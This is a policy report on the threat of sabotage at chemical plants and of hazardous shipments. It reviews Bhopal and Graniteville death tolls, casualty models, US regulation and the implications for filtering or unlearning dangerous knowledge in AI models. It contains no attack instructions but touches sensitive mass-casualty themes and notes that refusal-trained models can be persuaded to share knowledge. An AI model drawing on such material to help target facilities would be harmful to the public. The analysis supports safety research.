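# Sabotage of chemical plants and hazardous shipments: how large the threat is, and what it means for removing dangerous knowledge from AI models

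## Why are ordinary industrial chemicals discussed as a weapons threat?

Sabotage of chemical plants and hazardous shipments is the deliberate release, by physical or digital means, of poisonous material that industry already makes, stores or transports. US officials were discussing it as a form of terrorism by the end of the 1990s, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 made it a lasting concern of homeland security policy. AI developers try to keep their models from helping anyone poison large numbers of people, and much of that effort focuses on knowledge of how to make chemical weapons. Some security analysts think that someone who wanted to kill many people with gas would more likely release chemicals already in tanks than make a weapon. If they are right, the dangerous knowledge is about plants, trains and the people who can get near them, and removing the recipe for a nerve agent from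 a model may make it little safer.

### Industrial chemicals and warfare agents

A toxic industrial chemical is a poisonous substance that companies make, store or ship in bulk for ordinary industrial use. Chlorine and ammonia are the usual examples. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reports that such chemicals are found across many sectors of industry and agriculture. Because they are widely available, they are potentially more likely to be released, accidentally or deliberately, than chemicals made for war, according to FEMA's *Toxic Industrial Chemical*.

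Transport and security rules use a narrower term, toxic inhalation hazard, for a chemical that can injure or kill people who breathe it after a release. The term excludes industrial poisons that do harm mainly when swallowed. The US transport and homeland security departments give the legal definition in a Federal Register notice (2004). It covers gases and liquids known or presumed from tests to be so toxic to humans that a release in transit would endanger health. The departments say these materials serve the public in ways that range from purifying water and fertilising crops to fuelling the space shuttle.

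A chemical warfare agent, such as the nerve agent sarin, differs from an ordinary industrial chemical mainly in that someone developed or produced it to be a weapon. The same chemical can be both. Armies used chlorine, an industrial chemical, on the Western Front in the First World War. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, still lists chlorine as a choking agent.

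Industry produces toxic chemicals in far larger quantities than governments have declared as weapons. The US Geological Survey's *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia* (Brioche, 2026) estimates that world ammonia production in 2025 contained about 160 million tonnes of nitrogen; the ammonia itself weighs about a fifth more. In the United States, 88% of ammonia goes into fertiliser. Countries in the Chemical Weapons Convention declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, which they destroyed under inspection between 1997 and July 2023 (OPCW, 2023). The world's ammonia plants produce that weight in under four hours. A tonne of sarin is far more dangerous than a tonne of ammonia, so the comparison is no guide to harm, but it explains why governments can only regulate ammonia, while they could set out to abolish chemical weapons.

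Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's "general purpose criterion", any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless somebody makes, holds or uses it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose. Chlorine that a waterworks lawfully holds becomes a chemical weapon if someone releases it to kill. The treaty's declaration and inspection system is narrower. Governments declare, and inspectors check, facilities that handle chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1, the strictest, holds substances such as sarin that have little or no peaceful use. Chlorine is on none of the lists, but OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* cites it as a chemical of security concern that is very widely used in industry and has recently been used as a weapon. For unlisted chemicals of this kind, each government must adopt the "necessary measures"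 to prevent misuse, and each decides what those are.

Security rules for ordinary industrial chemicals have recently become weaker in the United States. From 2007, a federal programme called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk sites to meet 18 security standards and submit to inspection. According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, about 3,200 of the roughly 45,000 American facilities that handled hazardous chemicals in 2023 counted as high-risk. The programme's legal authority expired in July of that year. Since then, owners have decided for themselves how much security their sites need, with voluntary help from the government, a choice that a factory producing a Schedule 1 chemical would not have.

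Industrial chemicals are a concern because of their volume and accessibility, and hardly at all because of their potency. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a review of US strategy, cites an analysis of past attacks in which those using industrial chemicals were significantly less deadly than those using nerve agents. That analysis covers all kinds of chemical attacks, so it doesn't directly test what a release from bulk storage would do. The review concludes that industrial chemicals could still do substantial harm because they are so plentiful and widespread.

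### From chemical weapons to chemical plants

Linda-Jo Schierow, an analyst at the research service of the US Congress, reviewed the literature on chemical terrorism shortly after the 2001 attacks. According to her report, *Chemical Plant Security* (Schierow, 2003), until the mid to late 1990s reports dealt with how terrorists might acquire and use chemical weapons such as sarin or mustard gas. Experts mainly disagreed about how hard this would be. Some thought that producing an agent, and delivering enough of it to cause mass casualties, would be too difficult for most groups. Others replied that education, the internet and loose alliances between people with different skills were making it easier.

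The hazards of chemical plants were meanwhile treated as part of a separate field, industrial safety. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, Congress passed laws in 1986 and 1990 that required American companies to plan for accidental releases and tell the public about the dangers. The two fields began to overlap around the turn of the century. In a 1999 study that Schierow quotes, the GAO reported that scientific, intelligence and police experts believed terrorists would not need sophisticated knowledge to use an industrial chemical such as chlorine, but would need a good deal of it to cause mass casualties with some other chemicals and with most biological agents. A year later the Justice Department assessed whether publishing companies' accident analyses online would raise the risk of attack.

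The September 11 hijackers used ordinary commercial airliners as weapons, which gave a model for how terrorists might use industrial chemicals. Richard Falkenrath of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, drew the parallel explicitly. Falkenrath (2005) wrote in *Homeland Security* that toxic inhalation chemicals stood alone among America's remaining civilian vulnerabilities as "uniquely deadly, pervasive and susceptible to terrorist attack". This is about as strong as the argument gets, but it comes from an opinion article written to press for regulation, and Falkenrath did not estimate how likely such an attack was.

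Two longer studies gave the argument its usual form. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, prepared the earlier one, *Assessing Terrorist Motivations for Attacking Critical "Chemical" Infrastructure* (Ackerman, Bale and Moran, 2004), with money from the Department of Homeland Security. It examines why a terrorist group would choose a chemical site over some other target. One reason it gives is that a successful attack on certain sites could have effects on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, so a group seeking such effects could "sidestep" many of the technical and resource hurdles of acquiring the weapon. The core of the sabotage argument is that industry has already lawfully carried out, and paid for, chemistry that would have taken a weapons programme years.

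People who repeat the argument tend to leave out two reasons for caution from the same study. First, Ackerman and colleagues identified nine objectives for attacks on chemical sites, and killing people was only one of them. Others were to damage the economy, gain leverage in negotiations, steal chemicals for later use, and build up the group's own organisation. An attack on a chemical company is therefore not necessarily an attempt at mass poisoning. Second, they found so few recorded attacks that they considered it problematic to draw conclusions about motive from them.

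Homeland Security also requested the second study, the US National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Chemical Infrastructure* (2006). The study's committee considered releases from large stores, shortages of important chemicals, and the theft of or tampering with small amounts. It expected large releases of toxic gas to cause by far the most casualties, and expected catastrophic casualties only where large quantities were involved. The threat from bulk storage and transport is therefore different from that of the small-scale poisonings that fill much of the literature on chemical terrorism. The committee reasoned from past accidents, including Bhopal, that what had happened by accident could also be caused deliberately. This is a sound way to show that such an attack is possible, but it doesn't show how likely one is. Schierow had judged the near-term risk of death and injury from attacks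 on American chemical plants to be low, relative both to accidents and to attacks on other targets with conventional weapons.

### What counts as mass casualties

The word "catastrophic" is central to these documents, and it covers more than it seems to. The National Research Council adopted the definition in the government's National Response Plan, under which a catastrophic incident causes "large numbers of casualties and/or displaced persons, possibly in the tens of thousands". Casualties include the injured, and displaced persons include people who leave home for a few days and return unharmed. The definition could therefore cover both a gas cloud that forces a city to evacuate but kills nobody and a disaster on the scale of Bhopal.

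"Mass-casualty" has no settled meaning either. In a 1999 study, the GAO examined what terrorists would need to cause more than 1,000 casualties. One database that the National Academies rely on flags incidents of interest to people concerned with mass-casualty terrorism, with a threshold of five casualties. In this report, a mass-casualty release is one that kills or injures more than 1,000 people. Deaths and injuries are reported separately where the evidence allows, because toxic gas often injures far more people than it kills.

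### Three claims in one argument

The sabotage argument usually arrives in one piece, but it contains three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. A release of industrial chemicals can kill very many people.
2. Sabotage is the main route to such a release.
3. The critical knowledge concerns facilities and transport, and not chemistry.

The claim about scale has to be tested against accident records and casualty models. Bhopal shows that a disaster on that scale is possible. It is much harder to estimate how often a release would come anywhere near that toll, and worst-case planning figures can be misleading on this point.

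The claim that sabotage is the main route can't be tested without specifying what sabotage is being compared with. Sabotage may well look easier than making a warfare agent, which is the comparison Ackerman and colleagues had in mind when they wrote about sidestepping hurdles. It should also be compared with the accidents that happen in a very large industry. People who want to kill on a large scale may mostly choose guns and explosives rather than chemicals, so sabotage could be feasible for decades and still be rare.

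Sabotage is also distinct from other attacks that use the same chemicals. The National Academies cite an estimate that over 90% of the chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war involved industrial chemicals, chiefly chlorine. That estimate doesn't measure how often attackers released a chemical from the plant or vehicle that held it, so it isn't evidence that terrorists sabotage chemical plants.

Of the three claims, the one about knowledge has the least support. Its closest source is the 1999 GAO finding that using an industrial chemical takes less expertise than producing most agents. That doesn't show that knowledge of facilities and transport is what attackers lack. They might instead lack physical access, an insider's help or the wish to attack, in which case no body of knowledge would be critical and removing knowledge from an AI model would change little. Ackerman and colleagues thought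 that crippling the American chemical supply would require sophisticated knowledge of manufacturers, processes and distribution, but they also noted that causing a major accident does not necessarily take much technical expertise.

### Taking knowledge out of a model

The claim about knowledge is the one that directly affects AI developers, because of how they remove knowledge from models. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a very large first stage of training. It learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and each correction slightly changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Facts from the text are stored in these parameters, but no single parameter holds a fact such as the boiling point of ammonia, so nobody can simply open the model and delete it.

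Developers can act before a model learns dangerous knowledge or afterwards. In pretraining data filtering, they search the training text, usually with automatic classifiers, and take out documents or passages on the unwanted subject so that the model never learns from them. In unlearning, they change a model that is already trained, typically by training it further, so that it no longer shows the unwanted knowledge but keeps as much of the rest as possible. Both are forms of knowledge removal, which differs from training a model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, and somebody may be able to persuade or retrain it to share it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Experiments are needed to determine how well either method works.

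Any removal method requires someone to decide what to remove. A filter needs a description of the text to catch, and unlearning needs examples of the knowledge to suppress. If a developer defines the danger as chemical weapons, the target is agent knowledge, meaning how to make, purify, stabilise or disperse a toxic substance. That target excludes documents about how companies build, run and guard plants and shipments, since they contain nothing about making a poison. If the claim about knowledge is correct, the developer has removed the wrong thing, and a test that measures only agent knowledge will still indicate success.

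The obvious remedy is to remove knowledge about facilities and transport as well, but this involves a trade-off that governments have already faced. In 2004 the two departments behind the Federal Register notice were considering whether to take warning placards and other identifying marks off rail tank cars, because the marks could help a terrorist pick out a target. They had to weigh this against the needs of firefighters, who use the same placards to recognise a poisonous cargo from a distance and decide whether to evacuate the neighbourhood. Schierow had described the trade-off in general terms a year earlier. Restricting information might well be the cheapest way to reduce the risk from chemical plants, but it would leave the public knowing less and plant owners less accountable.

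## What do Bhopal and Graniteville show about scale?

The claim that a release of industrial chemicals can kill very many people rests mainly on accidents. For its attack scenarios, the National Research Council used the Bhopal disaster as a reference point for a release from storage and a 2005 train wreck in Graniteville, South Carolina, as one for a release in transit. The two accidents released similar weights of toxic gas, but Bhopal killed thousands of people and Graniteville killed nine.

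### Bhopal's death tolls

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticide, escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, puts the release at more than 40 tons. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* gives 41 metric tons, but Svendsen, Runkle and colleagues (2012), in *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters*, give 27. Broughton also says the storage tank held 40 tons, so the higher estimates may be based on the assumption that all of it reached the air.

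The Indian government reported that the gas exposed more than half a million people in a city of about 900,000, but nobody measured exposure at the time. Researchers who studied survivors a decade later had too little local weather data to reconstruct the cloud, according to Svendsen and colleagues, so they estimated each person's exposure from where they lived, how long they were in the gas and whether they had fled or sheltered. Compensation claims are also a poor guide to how many people were exposed. According to the Lok Sabha's *Compensation to Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims* (2011), a ministerial answer to the lower house of India's parliament, people registered 1,029,517 claims, more than the city's whole population, and officials awarded compensation in 574,376 cases.

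Estimates of the number of deaths vary even more. The lowest commonly quoted figure is 2,259. *Bhopal disaster*, an archived Wikipedia article, describes it as the official immediate toll, while The Week's *Bhopal disaster 35 years on* gives it as the number dead by the morning. Governance Now's *Bhopal gas tragedy* (2016) reports that the state government of Madhya Pradesh later confirmed 3,787 deaths, but that count was incomplete. The state listed 3,818 dead in 1990, according to *Bhopal Plant Disaster* (Peterson, 2008), and had certified 3,926 by the end of August 1991, according to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha (1991), the upper house of India's parliament.

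The official count of deaths from Bhopal rose over the decades. *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023), a Supreme Court of India judgment, records that the government's figure was 2,660 in 1988. The court assumed about 3,000 deaths when it approved a $470 million settlement in 1989. The figure was 5,295 by 2010 and 5,479 by October 2022. These last two are counts of compensation cases that officials classed as deaths, so they depend on which families filed a claim and could prove it.

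The Indian Council of Medical Research, a government body, followed the exposed population for a decade and attributed 12,167 deaths to the Bhopal disaster up to 1993. Sarangi (2012), in *Compensation to Bhopal gas victims*, cites this figure and argues that the true total is close to 25,000. According to a Deccan Herald account of the same study, 2,500 of the deaths had occurred by 1985, so about four-fifths came later. Sarangi also found that, in a separate case, the state government had given the Supreme Court a figure of 15,342, based on claims registered up to 1997.

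The official figure of roughly 5,000 deaths may be lower than the figure of roughly 15,000 because it counts accepted claims rather than filed ones. *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster*, compiled by Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that supports survivors, reports that families filed some 15,000 death claims and that the government accepted just over 5,000. Neither figure would then be a count of bodies, and both could miss families in which nobody survived to file, as well as people who fled the city and died elsewhere.

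All these estimates affected the argument over compensation, because a low toll made the 1989 settlement look adequate. Sarangi, who works at a clinic for survivors, was writing in support of a much larger claim, and by then the Indian government was also arguing that the settlement had assumed too few deaths. The evidence best supports several thousand deaths within days and probably more than 10,000 within a decade. The higher totals, which reach 30,000 in *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*, are possible but depend on extrapolation. Some excess mortality seems to have lasted for decades. Amnesty International (2024) cites a December 2018 study that found death rates 28% higher and illness rates 63% higher in the exposed population.

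The injured outnumbered the dead by about a hundred to one in the Bhopal compensation figures. Officials classified more than 90% of the injuries as minor. Sarangi disputes this, citing government hospital records that showed 502,686 people with chronic illnesses 18 years after the disaster.

### The dispute over sabotage at Bhopal

Union Carbide has long maintained that someone deliberately caused the Bhopal release. If so, Bhopal would be a precedent for mass killing by sabotage, not only an accident that a saboteur might imitate.

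The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* reported in December 1985 that Union Carbide and Indian officials disagreed about the cause of the disaster. Warren Anderson, the company's chairman, had told employees that the evidence pointed to "a deliberate act by a person on the scene", but the company had not suggested who might have had a motive. Srinivas Varadarajan, the government scientist who led the Indian investigation, saw no chance of sabotage. Indian officials blamed the plant's design and the way the company had run it.

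Each side had a lot to gain. A federal court in New York was about to consider whether American or Indian courts should hear claims worth billions of dollars, and a saboteur would have taken much of the blame off Union Carbide. The Indian government was building a case that the company had cut corners, and according to Broughton it also owned 22% of the subsidiary. The company's research director in Bhopal told the newspaper that both sides had to say what they were saying.

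Broughton writes that numerous independent sources have since challenged the sabotage theory, although the company was still blaming sabotage on its website in 2005. Peterson treats an accident during routine work as the generally accepted account. In June 2010 a Bhopal court found all the accused guilty, according to the Lok Sabha's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2014), and officials of the Indian subsidiary received two-year prison sentences. Without better evidence of sabotage, Bhopal should be counted as an accident.

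### Graniteville

Graniteville was a textile town of about 7,000 people. At about 2:39 a.m. on 6 January 2005, a freight train hit a parked train there because another crew had made a mistake with the track. The moving train included three tank cars of chlorine, and the crash punctured one. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192*, nine people died from inhaling chlorine, including the moving train's engineer. About 554 people with breathing difficulties went to local hospitals, which admitted 75. About 5,400 people living within a mile had to leave their homes for several days.

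The number of deaths at Graniteville is not in dispute, but the number of injured depends on who counted and when. *Public Health Consequences from Hazardous Substances Acutely Released During Rail Transit*, published within weeks by the CDC, the US public health agency, reported that at least 529 people sought care and 69 were admitted to hospital. Svendsen and colleagues later reported that 840 people had needed medical care. *Respiratory symptoms and lung function 8–10 months after community exposure to chlorine* (Clark, Chanda and colleagues, 2013) gives 1,384 known casualties. If the threshold for a mass-casualty release is 1,000 people killed or injured, Graniteville meets it by Clark and colleagues' count but falls well short by the NTSB's.

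Some of the injuries lasted. Clark and colleagues reported on 259 people screened eight to ten months after the crash. Of the 220 whose breathing tests were good enough to use, two-thirds had an abnormal result, including 65 people who had reported no lasting symptoms. The participants had signed up for a health registry, so they may have been sicker than their neighbours, and 18% of those screened had a chronic lung disease before the crash. The result is still a reason not to count everyone sent home from hospital as unharmed.

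Published figures for the amount of chlorine are closer than they look. The usual figure is 60 tons, meaning American short tons, which are about a tenth lighter than metric tonnes. Clark and colleagues give the same amount in metric units, 54,422 kilograms. *Temporal Trends in Cardiovascular Hospital Discharges Following a Mass Chlorine Exposure Event* (Howell, Vena and colleagues, 2019) gives "nearly 60,000 kg", probably because somebody read short tons as metric ones. The CDC's early estimate was 11,500 gallons of "chlorine gas", but the agency must have meant liquid chlorine, because that volume of liquid weighs a little over 60 tonnes and the same volume of gas would weigh very little.

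A timeline from the Natural Hazards Center, a research centre in Colorado, has the car carrying 131 tons and losing 70% of it at once, which would be 92 tons, well above the usual figure. The NTSB's full report, quoted at length in *Train Wreck and Hazardous Material Chlorine Release, Graniteville SC*, gives the car's load as 90 tons, so the 131 tons may be the weight of the car and its cargo together. Seventy per cent of 90 tons is 63, close to the usual figure. *New study examines effects of Graniteville, S.C., chlorine gas disaster* gives a lower range of 42 to 60 tons, but this uncertainty doesn't change the order of magnitude.

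### Deaths per tonne

The Graniteville accident caused 0.17 deaths per tonne of chlorine, assuming a release of 54 tonnes. At Bhopal, even the lowest official toll works out to 56 deaths per tonne, assuming a release of 40 tonnes.

| Bhopal deaths | Who counted, and over what period | Deaths per tonne | Multiple of Graniteville |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,259 | Official count of immediate deaths | 56 | 340 |
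| 3,787 | State government, deaths confirmed as caused by the gas | 95 | 570 |
| 5,479 | Compensation cases classed as deaths, to October 2022 | 137 | 820 |
| 10,000 | Highest estimate for the first few days in Broughton | 250 | 1,500 |
| 12,167 | Indian Council of Medical Research, to 1993 | 304 | 1,800 |
| 15,342 | State government, from claims registered to 1997 | 384 | 2,300 |

Graniteville's nine deaths all came within hours, so the fairest comparison is with Bhopal's immediate toll. The difference is several hundredfold on the official figures. If only 27 tonnes escaped at Bhopal, every multiple in the table rises by about half.

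Much of the difference comes from the number of people the gas reached. Deaths per tonne can be split into two factors:

deaths per tonne = people exposed per tonne × deaths per person exposed

About 550,000 people were affected at Bhopal, or almost 14,000 per tonne, according to Chemistry World's *Forty years on from the Bhopal disaster what lessons have been learnt?*. At Graniteville, the figure is 100 per tonne if the 5,400 evacuees stand in for the people exposed. On that basis, the number of people exposed per tonne was nearly 140 times larger at Bhopal. The share of them who died differed much less. At Bhopal, about 0.4% of those affected died immediately on the lowest official count, or 0.7% if all 3,787 confirmed deaths are included, compared with 0.17% of the Graniteville evacuees.

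This comparison is rough because "exposed" means something different in each place, and many of Graniteville's evacuees never breathed chlorine. If only Graniteville's 1,384 known casualties count as exposed, 0.65% of them died, about the same share as at Bhopal. Whether or not the evacuees are counted, the size of the exposed population explains more of the gap in deaths than any other factor.

Many people lived close to the Bhopal plant partly because of how the city had grown. According to Peterson's case study, the population rose from roughly 300,000 when the company began building in the late 1960s to about 900,000 by 1984. Migrants looking for work built shelters on vacant land beside the plant. A 1975 city plan set aside a district for hazardous industry about 15 miles from the centre, but state planners classed the plant as general industry and let it expand where it was. In April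 1984, eight months before the disaster, the state gave the settlers certificates of ownership.

The substances also differed: methyl isocyanate at Bhopal and chlorine at Graniteville. There is no reason to expect a tonne of each to do the same harm. The towns and the responses differed too, so these two accidents can't show how much of the difference in harm was due to the substance.

Warning and medical care were poor at Bhopal. The plant soon switched off the sirens that people outside could hear, and residents had no instructions about what to do. Doctors didn't know which gas had poisoned their patients or how to treat them. The city had 1,800 hospital beds and 300 doctors, and Broughton notes that it had no emergency system for mass casualties. At Graniteville the authorities learned of the emergency far sooner. Dispatchers paged fire, sheriff and emergency services within a minute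 of the first call, according to the Federal Highway Administration.

The emergency response deserves only limited credit for Graniteville's low toll, however. The NTSB found that the eight civilians killed died within minutes of exposure. Many, if not all, were probably dead before rescuers arrived or could safely begin a search. The state of emergency that made local authorities responsible for ordering an evacuation came at noon, more than nine hours after the crash. Good hospital care may well have saved some of the 75 people admitted, but even if all 75 had died, deaths per tonne would still have been far below Bhopal's.

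Comparing chlorine accidents with each other also shows that tonnage does not by itself determine the harm. In June 2004 a train collision in Texas released between 41 and 54 tonnes, depending on whether one uses the CDC's early figure or the later one in *Public Health Consequences on Vulnerable Populations from Acute Chemical Releases*. Two people died from the gas, and a third from the impact. The largest of these releases was in West Virginia in 2016, when a tank car lost 178,400 pounds (81 tonnes), about 50% more than at Graniteville. ISHN's *Toxic release that injured 8 prompts rail tank car safety recommendations* reports eight injuries.

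### From accidents to attacks

Bhopal shows that a release from an ordinary industrial plant can kill thousands of people. One well-documented case is enough to establish this, so the uncertainty over the exact toll matters less here than it does to survivors.

An attack could cause a worse release than any accident so far, partly because an attacker who wanted to kill would leave less to chance. But an attack could also fail, or cause a release that harms few people. Broughton describes the Bhopal plant's safety equipment and procedures as far below those at its sister plant in West Virginia, so neglect at the site accounts for part of the death toll, and we can't assume that a release at a better-run plant would kill as many people.

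The National Research Council offered its historical cases as "some perspective on the magnitude" of what its scenarios might involve, and warned that the list was not comprehensive. The cases vary widely. Along with Graniteville and Bhopal, the list includes a 1979 train derailment in Mississauga, Ontario, and a 1987 release at a Texas refinery. The cargo at Mississauga included chlorine, and about 250,000 people left their homes for almost a week, but nobody died. The Texas release sent more than 1,000 people for treatment, with no deaths listed. Both the Mississauga and Texas events might count as catastrophic under the National Response Plan's definition.

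Bhopal and Graniteville can't show how likely a high death toll is, because people study these accidents for their severity. Bhopal is widely called the worst industrial accident in history, and *Engaging a Chemical Disaster Community* ranks Graniteville among the worst exposures of the general US population to chlorine gas. By contrast, the CDC reviewed 1,165 releases of hazardous substances on railways that health departments in 16 states had reported between 1999 and 2004, and only 46 of them (4%) injured anyone. Four people died, three of them in the Texas collision. These figures show that Bhopal and Graniteville were far from typical, but they can't be used to estimate the odds of deaths from a ruptured tank car, because reporting was voluntary and three-quarters of the releases were under 70 gallons.

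Better accident records could show what share of large releases kill many people, but not how often attacks will occur. That depends on attackers' intentions and abilities, and only the record of attacks provides evidence about those. To estimate the severity of releases that have never happened, planners mostly rely on casualty models. Graniteville is one of the few places where they can compare a model's prediction with a known number of deaths.

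## How reliable are predictions of mass death from a chemical release?

Official US figures for the danger from a chemical release range from about 900,000 to 89 million people. None of these figures is a forecast of deaths, although people sometimes cite them as if they were.

### What the official figures count

The US Army Surgeon General's office drafted one of the most alarming estimates in October 2001. The Washington Post's *U.S. chemical plants vulnerable* (2002) made it public the following March, reporting that a terrorist attack on a toxic chemical plant in a densely populated area could leave as many as 2.4 million people "killed or injured". The draft's middle-range estimates went as high as 903,400.

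The GAO's *Homeland Security: Voluntary Initiatives Are Under Way at Chemical Facilities* (2003) reports that Army officials later described the 2.4 million as people who might ask for medical treatment, including those with minor irritation and those who were only worried. The Army had proposed the figure at an informal meeting of several agencies, based on "generic estimates". The figure is hard to use because neither account separates deaths from other cases. At Graniteville, for comparison, about 60 people went to hospital for every one who died.

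The best-known figure, 123 facilities with more than a million people at risk, comes from accident planning. Under the Clean Air Act, about 15,000 American sites that held more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals had to prepare risk management plans for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In each plan, the company estimated how far a toxic cloud from a worst-case accident would travel before it thinned to relatively harmless levels. The population at risk is everyone who lives inside a circle of that radius around the site.

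The circle held more than a million people at 123 sites, between 100,000 and a million at about 600, and between 10,000 and 100,000 at about 2,300. At the remaining sites, roughly four in five of the total, it held fewer than 10,000. The count is more than 20 years old, so it doesn't describe today's industry.

The EPA never presented these numbers as likely casualties. It told the GAO that even a worst-case release would affect fewer people than the circle contains, because a real cloud would cover only a fraction of it. The scenarios also leave out the active safety systems that many companies use to limit a release. But the EPA wrote the rules with accidents in mind, and the GAO thought it conceivable that an attack on some sites could do more harm than the worst-case scenarios.

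The GAO found no specific data on what a successful terrorist attack on a chemical facility would do. Besides the accident scenarios and the Army's draft, it had little to cite except a 2002 Brookings Institution report that ranked attacks on toxic chemical plants behind only biological and atomic attacks in possible fatalities.

The National Academies review of 2024 describes 123 American facilities with enough toxic industrial chemicals to be "capable of killing one million or more people", citing a 2006 work by Kosal. This is almost certainly the EPA's count, since the number of sites and the threshold both match. But the EPA counted people who might be exposed, and its data don't support treating that number as deaths. The Washington Post made a milder version of the mistake in 2002, when it wrote that the Army's estimate implied more than twice as many casualties as the EPA's scenarios.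 The Army's estimate covered people who might be killed, injured or simply worried, while the EPA's scenarios counted everyone living inside a circle around a plant.

The newest figure is even broader. The GAO audit of September 2026 cites a Department of Homeland Security estimate that, as of 2025, more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of facilities using high-risk chemicals. That is about a quarter of the US population, but they are spread around many sites, and no single release could reach more than a small part of them. The estimate uses the same two-mile distance for every site, regardless of which chemicals it holds or how much. Officials worry about some of these chemicals because someone might steal them to make explosives, so part of the 89 million may face little danger from toxic gas. The department's officials said the possible harm ranges from deaths at the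 facility itself to the equivalent of a nuclear explosion, which is too wide a range to plan with.

### From a circle to a death toll

The population at risk from a chemical release can be far larger than the death toll. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 people live spread evenly across the circle around a plant. The circle covers every direction because nobody knows beforehand which way the wind will blow. In an accident, the wind carries the gas over a twelfth of the circle, where about 8,300 people live. Some of them are out of town, some are indoors, and some live far enough away that the gas has thinned by the time it arrives. If one in ten of the 8,300 needs treatment and one in a hundred dies, about 830 people need treatment and about 83 die, out of a population at risk of 100,000.

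As a formula:

deaths = population at risk × share in the cloud's path × share of those people who die

The shares in a real release could be larger or smaller than these. But where a circle holds exactly a million people, a release could kill a million only if both shares were 100%, meaning the gas spread in every direction at once and killed everyone it reached. Even at Bhopal, the immediate deaths in official counts were under 1% of the people affected. A million deaths would be more than 30 times the highest estimate of the Bhopal toll, which includes deaths over decades.

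The circle is still useful for its original purpose. A fire service has to plan for everyone who might be downwind, and warning too many people does less harm than missing some. But a security official comparing threats needs an estimate of how many people would die, which requires combining the circle with a good deal of other information.

### Testing the models on three train accidents

Casualty models are meant to supply that information through a chain of steps. The analyst describes what has happened, calculates how much gas escapes and how quickly, works out where the cloud goes and how it thins, estimates who is in its way, and then estimates how many injuries and deaths the gas they breathe will cause. The step that tracks the cloud is called a dispersion model.

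*Comparison of six widely-used dense gas dispersion models* (Hanna, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2008) compares the models' predictions for three American railcar accidents that released chlorine: Graniteville, the 2004 train collision in Texas, and a release during unloading at Festus, Missouri. The researchers took inputs from public sources such as NTSB accident reports and gave each model the same release rate. The predicted gas concentrations usually agreed to within a factor of two.

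Models that share an omission tend to make the same error, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right. None of the six calculations accounted for chlorine that leaves the cloud by reacting in the air or settling on the ground. Hanna and colleagues expected the real concentrations to have been lower than the calculated ones.

Nobody had measured the gas at any of the three sites while most of it was escaping, so the models could be checked only against the number of people harmed. *Gaps in Toxic Industrial Chemical (TIC) Model Systems* (Hanna and Chang) reports that casualty estimates from several widely used systems "far exceeded" the number observed. For Graniteville, the predicted concentrations, combined with the usual health standards, implied deaths over a much wider area than the one where people died. *Jack Rabbit II Inter-model Comparison Exercise* (Chang, Hanna and Mazzola,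 2019) puts the actual maximum for such accidents at fewer than ten "casualties", which must mean deaths, since hundreds of people were injured at Graniteville alone.

This test is limited because it covers only three accidents, one chemical and a handful of deaths. With numbers that small, the results depend a good deal on where people happened to be standing. Hanna and Chang don't say how many times too high the predictions were, so there is no standard correction to apply to other predictions. However, the errors all seem to be overestimates, and decision makers had begun to doubt the models because of them.

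Hanna and Chang found possible causes at every step of the chain:

- Analysts seldom know exactly what happened. In the Texas collision, emergency crews didn't learn that chlorine was escaping until they reached the scene, and then couldn't get close enough to inspect the damage. Some of the conditions were still uncertain after months of analysis.
- The rate at which a pressurised liquid escapes and turns to gas is among the harder problems in fluid dynamics.
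- Most of the models assumed flat ground with nothing on it, and left out the loss of gas to soil, plants and other surfaces. Hanna and Chang calculated that this loss could be very large, though they wanted more research on it.
- Population data show where people live, but not whether they are at home, or indoors, when the cloud passes.
- The link between breathing a gas and dying from it rests on a few human cases and some animal studies, and experts sometimes build in a margin of caution. That is sensible in a safety standard but inflates an estimate of deaths.

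Errors in a chain like this multiply. If three steps each overstate the harm twofold, the final estimate is eight times the true figure, even though no single step looks badly wrong.

Emergency planners face the same difficulty. *Toxic gas dispersion models* estimates how far from a hypothetical chlorine accident the public would need protection. The distance changes with the choice of model or official guidebook, and with assumptions about the release that responders on the scene could not check.

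### The Jack Rabbit trials

The Department of Homeland Security and its partners, including the chlorine industry, the railways and the Canadian government, carried out a series of outdoor experiments called Jack Rabbit at an Army proving ground in the Utah desert. According to *Jack Rabbit II* (Fox, 2019), one of the main reasons was that prediction models did not fit the evidence from earlier fatal chlorine disasters. Nobody had ever tested a rapid chlorine release on a realistic scale, and emergency services had too little information when they trained for one.

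The 2010 trials used fairly small releases of chlorine and ammonia. According to Hanna and Chang's *Chlorine and Anhydrous Ammonia Concentrations Observed and Simulated*, one idea behind the trials was that a dense cloud might linger around the ruptured tank. The gas would then reach places farther away more slowly, and at lower concentrations, than predicted by a model that assumes it all moves away at once. The cloud did linger in some of the trials. This offers a partial explanation for the low death tolls, but nobody took measurements at Graniteville, so the trials can't show how much the gas lingered there.

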